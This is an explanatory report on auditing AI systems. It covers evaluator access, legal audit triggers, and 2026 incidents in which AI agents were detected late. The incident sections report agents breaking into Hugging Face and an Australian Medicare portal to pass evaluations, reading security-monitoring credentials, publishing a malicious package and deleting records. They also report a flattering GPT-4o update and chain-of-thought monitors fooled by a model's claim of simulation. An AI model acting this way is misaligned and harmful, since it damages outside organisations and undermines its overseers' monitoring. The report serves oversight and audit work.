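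AI companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Stolen model weights could help criminals, and detailed knowledge of a filter could help someone bypass it. The usual solution is to control access instead of refusing it. Auditors can work on company premises, use monitored computers or inspect sensitive data for a limited time. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Gomez and colleagues.

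A secure test environment can also stop the company from watching the auditors' tests and preparing its model for them. But Brundage and colleagues report that one promising setup for tests that protect both sides has so far run only on small, non-production systems. They recommend that AI auditors follow the practice of financial auditors and draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could get a better audit result by withholding damaging evidence than by providing it.

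Each audit takes staff time for interviews, document requests and follow-up work, often from the engineers who are also responsible for safety. Collecting evidence automatically can reduce these requests, but somebody has to build and maintain the software. Automation saves the most time on evidence that auditors need often, such as a list of permissions, and the least on questions they ask only once.

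An auditor's fee should not depend on a favourable result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope for another contract. Other professions become concerned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit and seven to stay within 15%. There are few frontier developers, so a specialised firm might not find enough clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary and call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors.

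Qualified people are similarly scarce. If a company recruits auditors from its safety team, they may have to review controls they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before they do so. For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies contribute to narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. Automated checks raise the same problem, so an auditor who wrote the program that compares permissions should let somebody else test it with planted errors.

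### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By the end of November, both companies had reached agreements with evaluators, but on different terms.

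Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses.

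On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a second arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

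Most evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, and METR is in the highest.

Redactions limited what readers could check in an earlier METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say that this evidence had been redacted. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redacted details could help other companies develop AI faster, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He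 also said that the review began before the September pledge and is separate from it.

METR was nevertheless able to publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

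OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and conditions differ:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can speak with |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
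| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; access only to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

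Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to interview employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak with other staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an ordinary employee does not need approval for each colleague they talk to. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what Altman pledged, although it covers only one evaluator.

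OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so evaluators still depend on the companies for access. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. They may reveal a dangerous tendency in a model, but they will not show deployers whether the provider has changed the model it serves.

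### What triggers a check under the law

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system is in use | Provider and deployer | Continuing observation |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Provider | New conformity assessment |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The last bias audit is more than a year old | Employer or employment agency | Calendar audit |
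| Illinois SB 315 | Each year from 2028 | Large AI developer | Calendar audit |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) change plans | A planned change to a medical device | Manufacturer | Tests agreed in advance |

#### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest operating duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only compares paper suppliers would probably fall outside this group. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

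Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems. A company could therefore keep these logs and still lack some details an auditor needs, such as the permission that allowed each tool call.

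Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). If logs are kept for only six months, an annual audit would have none for half the year. The duty to keep logs does not give a deployer a general right to see the provider's logs, so the deployer may need a contract that grants access.

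Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how often deployers should check or which statistical test to use.

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a provider documents in advance that its recruitment system will learn from new applications within stated limits, learning within those limits is not a substantial modification. An unplanned switch to a new model that makes the system less accurate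 may be one, and the system would then need a new conformity assessment.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. It may take on these duties without realizing it, for example by replacing the model in a recruitment system it bought. Comparing the system with its baseline can reveal the change, but a lawyer or auditor has to decide whether it was substantial.

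The Act also requires a written agreement when a company provides a high-risk system built on another company's model. Under Article 25, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A company that only uses a finished system doesn't have the same right, but the provider's instructions must describe planned changes and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

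Post-market monitoring is the Act's closest requirement to a continuous audit. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. It does not require an independent auditor or automated tests at a fixed frequency. Gomez and colleagues say that continuous auditing fits the Act's provisions on such monitoring, and ETSI's specification offers one method, but the Act does not require continuous auditing or the use of ETSI's method.

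Some high-risk systems also need certification by an outside body, which must periodically audit the provider's quality management. For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers assess conformity themselves. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to making the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about systemic risks. They can use internal or external auditors for this work.

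#### New York City's annual bias audit

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The law sets a date for the audit but has no explicit rule about changes to the model. An employer might argue that an audit from January still covers a tool whose model the vendor replaced in March. The law also places the duty on the employer, although the vendor may hold most of the evidence.

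Compliance appears to be low but is hard to measure. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge whether theirs does, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is ignoring the law or has no covered tool.

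Enforcers also have difficulty telling which companies must be audited, and an annual audit requirement provides little protection if nobody can tell who it covers. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city enforcement agency's review of 32 companies, which had found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

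#### Illinois's audits of large developers

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, whereas New York City's law concerns employers that use hiring tools. An annual schedule suits subjects that change slowly, such as governance. But a developer could release several models between audits, so a deployer would still need its own checks.

#### Changes approved in advance

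The FDA can approve some future changes to a medical device before they happen. Since a 2022 amendment to American medical device law, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan together with an application to sell the device. The agency's guidance describes three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a program on images from a new type of scanner.
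2. A protocol that sets out the data, tests, acceptance limits and update procedure.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect each other.

If a change follows the approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application. If the retrained program misses its accuracy limit, the plan does not permit the update. A significant change outside the plan, such as using the program to diagnose a different disease, will usually need a new application.

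These plans do not require a continuous audit either, although the guidance asks manufacturers to describe how they will monitor updated devices in real use. The method could also help a deployer that uses no medical devices. For example, the purchasing company could approve updates to its price list in advance, provided each one passes the same set of price comparisons. An automated check would then accept updates that pass and raise an alert for any other change, including a new permission to pay.

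## What have real incidents shown about detection?

In most published incidents, the company responsible already had a record of the harm, but nobody had read or understood it. Three of the four agent incidents from 2026 described here happened while AI companies were training or testing models, often with fewer safeguards and less monitoring than in their products. They are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in production, but they show how long records of harm can go unread.

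### The Medicare files

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to research Australian government spending on medicines. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it also opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance programme, runs this public website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

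Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, give the dates in Australian time:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
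| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it starts from 18 June, the date in the United States. Either way, about two thirds of the delay came before OpenAI documented the incident, and better detection would have shortened only that part.

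OpenAI had records of the incident from the start, but found it only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, begun after the attack on Hugging Face in July. A simple live check that compared the agent's actions with its task could have raised an alert the same day, because the task included reading public statistics but not running commands or writing files on a government server.

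Services Australia did not notice the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency had logs, which its staff later used to check OpenAI's account. The agent had also created a file on the server, so regularly comparing the server's files with an approved list might have revealed the file, if it was still there when the check ran.

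OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this and rated the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the incident and the company's response. According to IT-Online, OpenAI now said that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email. An auditor who relied on the first email would have misjudged the incident's severity.

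### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for ways to pass the evaluation, and they obtained credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It announced this on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Those records could show what the agents had done on its servers, but OpenAI held the records that identified them.

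OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe them:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance does not reach the leaders who handle the July incident |
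| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of an internal server | The security team opens an incident, repairs the server and lets evaluations resume |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigates and links its agents to the attack on 20 July |

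A published detection time is hard to interpret without its starting point. OpenAI recognised its role nine days after the attack, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after the observations in May.

When the security team rebuilt the server in July, it also cleared the agents' message board, which was useful evidence of what they had been doing. The agents set up another board within days. The company's leaders had treated the event as a security problem with one server and had not yet understood that separate agents were working together.

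OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It monitored many training runs and most internal coding work this way, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That is plausible, but OpenAI tested its monitors on old records of an incident it already understood, after using what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitors. It does not say how much those improvements contribute to the one-day figure. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the attack and allowed the evaluation to go on, and they might have done the same after another alert.

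OpenAI has since changed how it detects problems and responds to alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the work continued when responders were unsure. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

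Axios reported that the agents also reached OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to interfere with evidence of its own actions, so monitoring credentials need to be kept separate from the agent, as the logs do.

### Anthropic's search through old evaluations

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Within a day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

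In the first case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

When Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. By contrast, the public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, though 15 systems had installed it by then. The registry checks everything that people upload, so it could catch the package without any information about whether it came from an AI model, or why.

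A test for internet access before each evaluation would probably have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic now recommends verifying the configuration before every evaluation. It has also built a program that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

#### How much a sample would have caught

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July it searched 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a breach, about one in 23,500.

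A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs and recognised every breach in them would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs with a breach (1 − 0.99^6). A 95% chance would have required reading about 39% of the runs. Even then, the reviewer might have found only the incident that involved four runs and missed the other two, which involved one run each.

A letter from US Representative Casar's office says that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The timing supports this criticism, because the review that found the breaches followed another company's disclosure, not an alert.

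#### The fourth incident

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the company found this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026. This raised the longest delay from about three months to about seven.

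The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs. A web address is therefore an obvious clue only to someone who already knows about the breach.

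Anthropic also tested its newer checks on the old incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package case, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning should also check facts against another source, such as whether the network connection was real.

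Anthropic had to correct its first interpretation too. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also reported that the model in the first case had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

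### Two hours of exposed data at Meta

The news site The Information reported that in March 2026, during ordinary work at Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without asking the engineer first. The colleague followed the advice, and for about two hours employees could access company and user data they had no permission to see.

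The data was exposed for two hours, so somebody must have noticed the problem within that time, which is fast compared with the other incidents. A permission check like the one described earlier would have missed it if it covered only the agent's own account, because a person changed the access. To catch such a case, the company has to compare access to the data itself with the access someone approved, after every change. A rule that the agent may not post without the engineer's consent would have raised an alert even earlier.

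### A GPT-4o update that users liked

A company can also approve a change, test it and still miss the harm. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. It described the mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

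The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which some users receive the new version and others the old one. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

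The A/B test could not have settled the question, since people often like flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The training and the test therefore both favoured answers that pleased users. Running the same test more often and with more users would have made the company more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

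Comparing the served model with the approved baseline would not have revealed the problem either, because OpenAI had approved the model it was serving. The company needed to test whether the model would still give correct but unwelcome answers, such as advising against a reckless plan when the user is enthusiastic about it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even if the measurements looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add an optional trial phase for users. Letting concerns block a release matters most for an audit. Testers could already express unease, but there was no rule for what should happen next, and this change gives their judgement a formal effect.

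### Anthropic's serving faults

Routine changes to Anthropic's servers, not new weights, caused the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Fix or first rollback | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Some answers contained wrong characters, such as Thai letters in English text | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
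| Some servers made errors in choosing the next token | 25 August | 4 September | 10 days |

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on a small group of servers. These checks did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they could not easily examine the bad answers.

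On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers sharply increased the number sent to the wrong servers. Complaints rose the same day, but staff did not at first connect them to the change. A single timeline of complaints and deployments would have made the connection easier to see, although companies like Anthropic make many changes, and most of them coincide with some complaint.

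More frequent quality tests would have been of limited help in the early weeks. The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A program sending one independent test request every hour would have sent 576 by 29 August, and only about five would have reached a wrong server. If those five answers were only slightly worse, the average score would barely have changed. At the peak, when the fault affected 16% of requests, it would have affected nearly four of the day's 24 test requests.

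Anthropic could have found this fault more easily by checking where each request was routed. The company knows which type of server each request should reach, so a program could compare this with the server that answered and raise an alert on a single mismatch, without judging the quality of the text. A customer could not have run this check unless each response identified the server.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

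### The delays compared

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These filters did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the gap was unintentional, a daily test message that the filters should block, sent by the same route as the contractors' chats, could have revealed it on the first day.

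| Case | Setting | Time until the company recognised the problem | Evidence that existed earlier | Check that might have been faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | Training and evaluation | About 8 weeks | Records of the run | A live rule against changing outside systems |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | 9 days from the attack | Observations in May, an alert in June | A pause after the June alert |
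| Anthropic's first three breaches | Evaluation | Up to about 3 months | Transcripts | A test for internet access before each run |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | Evaluation | About 7 months | Transcripts that the first search missed | The same test |
| Meta's internal agent | Production | Less than 2 hours | Access settings | A comparison of data access after each change |
| GPT-4o update | Production | About 3 days | Testers' doubts before release | A sycophancy test |
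| Anthropic's serving faults | Production | About 1 to 4 weeks | Users' complaints | A comparison of intended and actual servers |
| Contractors' chats | Work by contractors | Up to 11 months | No filter results for these chats | A daily test message by the same route |

The times are not strictly comparable. For the serving faults, they run to the first fix or rollback. For the contractors' chats, they cover the whole period without filters, though someone may have recognised the problem earlier. Two cases from earlier sections fit the same range. People noticed Grok's altered instructions within a day, while the change to postmark-mcp had no public advisory for at least nine days.

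Problems were detected fastest when many people could see the result. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days, and X's users saw Grok's replies at once. The serving faults are a partial exception, because users complained for weeks before Anthropic could explain the cause. When a single test run went wrong, nobody complained because nobody was waiting for its results. An agent that works overnight on a company's internal files is closer to that test run than to ChatGPT, so automated checks are more valuable there.

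### Missing, unread and misjudged evidence

The main problem with the contractors' chats was that there were no filter results to examine. Hugging Face also lacked evidence. It could not identify the company behind the attack from its logs, though this was not its fault. More analysis does not help in such cases. Somebody has to create the missing record, get it from another party or run a test case through the gap in monitoring.

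The Medicare case and Anthropic's breaches were detected late because nobody had read the transcripts that both companies had stored. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look. Continuous checks should help most in cases like these, because a program can read every transcript on the day it is written. But the program needs a complete list of what to read. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the relevant transcripts were not in the set it searched.

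The people who reviewed the GPT-4o update examined the evidence, but they asked only whether users liked the new model. They should also have asked whether it told users unwelcome truths. Similarly, after the July outage at OpenAI, the team restored the server and its security without asking why separate agents were communicating. Faster checks using the same criteria would still have passed the update and closed the incident.

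The June alert at OpenAI falls between these groups. Staff traced it to its source but decided to let the evaluation continue. Anthropic describes the same weakness in its training process, where reviewers dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long. Its remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning, which will create more work for reviewers unless the warnings also become more accurate.

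### Selection and hindsight

These cases are a biased sample. Companies can report only the incidents they discover, and they may publish only those that the law, the press or their own policies make hard to keep quiet. The sample also understates detection delays. If an agent entered a system in June 2026 and nobody notices until 2028, any comparison made this year will omit that case, even though it would have the longest delay.

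The discoveries of the 2026 incidents were linked. The investigation of the July Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to the Medicare files, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. If the July attack had failed, several of these incidents might still be unknown. The cluster of discoveries therefore shows that companies had started to look, but it is weaker evidence of whether agents had become more dangerous that summer.

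Most of the accounts also come from the companies responsible. These companies have the best evidence, and in these cases they published embarrassing details, but they chose which details to publish and which checks to test after the incidents.

Hindsight makes the early signals look clearer than they were. Axios quotes OpenAI as saying that some of them could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". To judge the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June, an auditor would need to know how many similar alerts they received that month and how many were harmless. If they received 300 and all the others were harmless, the decision was understandable and the remedy is a better detector. A stricter rule for stopping evaluations would be the remedy if they received only three.

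The same caution applies to the checks suggested in the table. Each would probably have worked in its own incident, because someone chose it after learning what happened. A company that had installed all eight beforehand would have had to handle their false alarms, and would still have been exposed to failures that none of them was designed to detect.

No published study appears to have measured whether continuous auditing helps organisations detect incidents sooner. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted changes, such as the altered models and falsified logs described earlier, and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's trials of new monitors on past incidents. These measure whether a detector raises an alert, but not how long an organisation takes to understand the alert and respond.

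A proper study could introduce harmless changes at random times into many similar systems, some with continuous checks and some with only periodic audits, and record how long each company took to reach a correct finding. It should also count false alarms and the staff hours spent on them. The time to an alert would almost certainly fall, since a daily check finds a lasting change after half a day on average and an annual audit after six months. It is much less certain that the time to a useful response would fall. If OpenAI had detected the Medicare access within an hour but then taken as long to report it as it did, Services Australia would still have waited about four weeks for the email.
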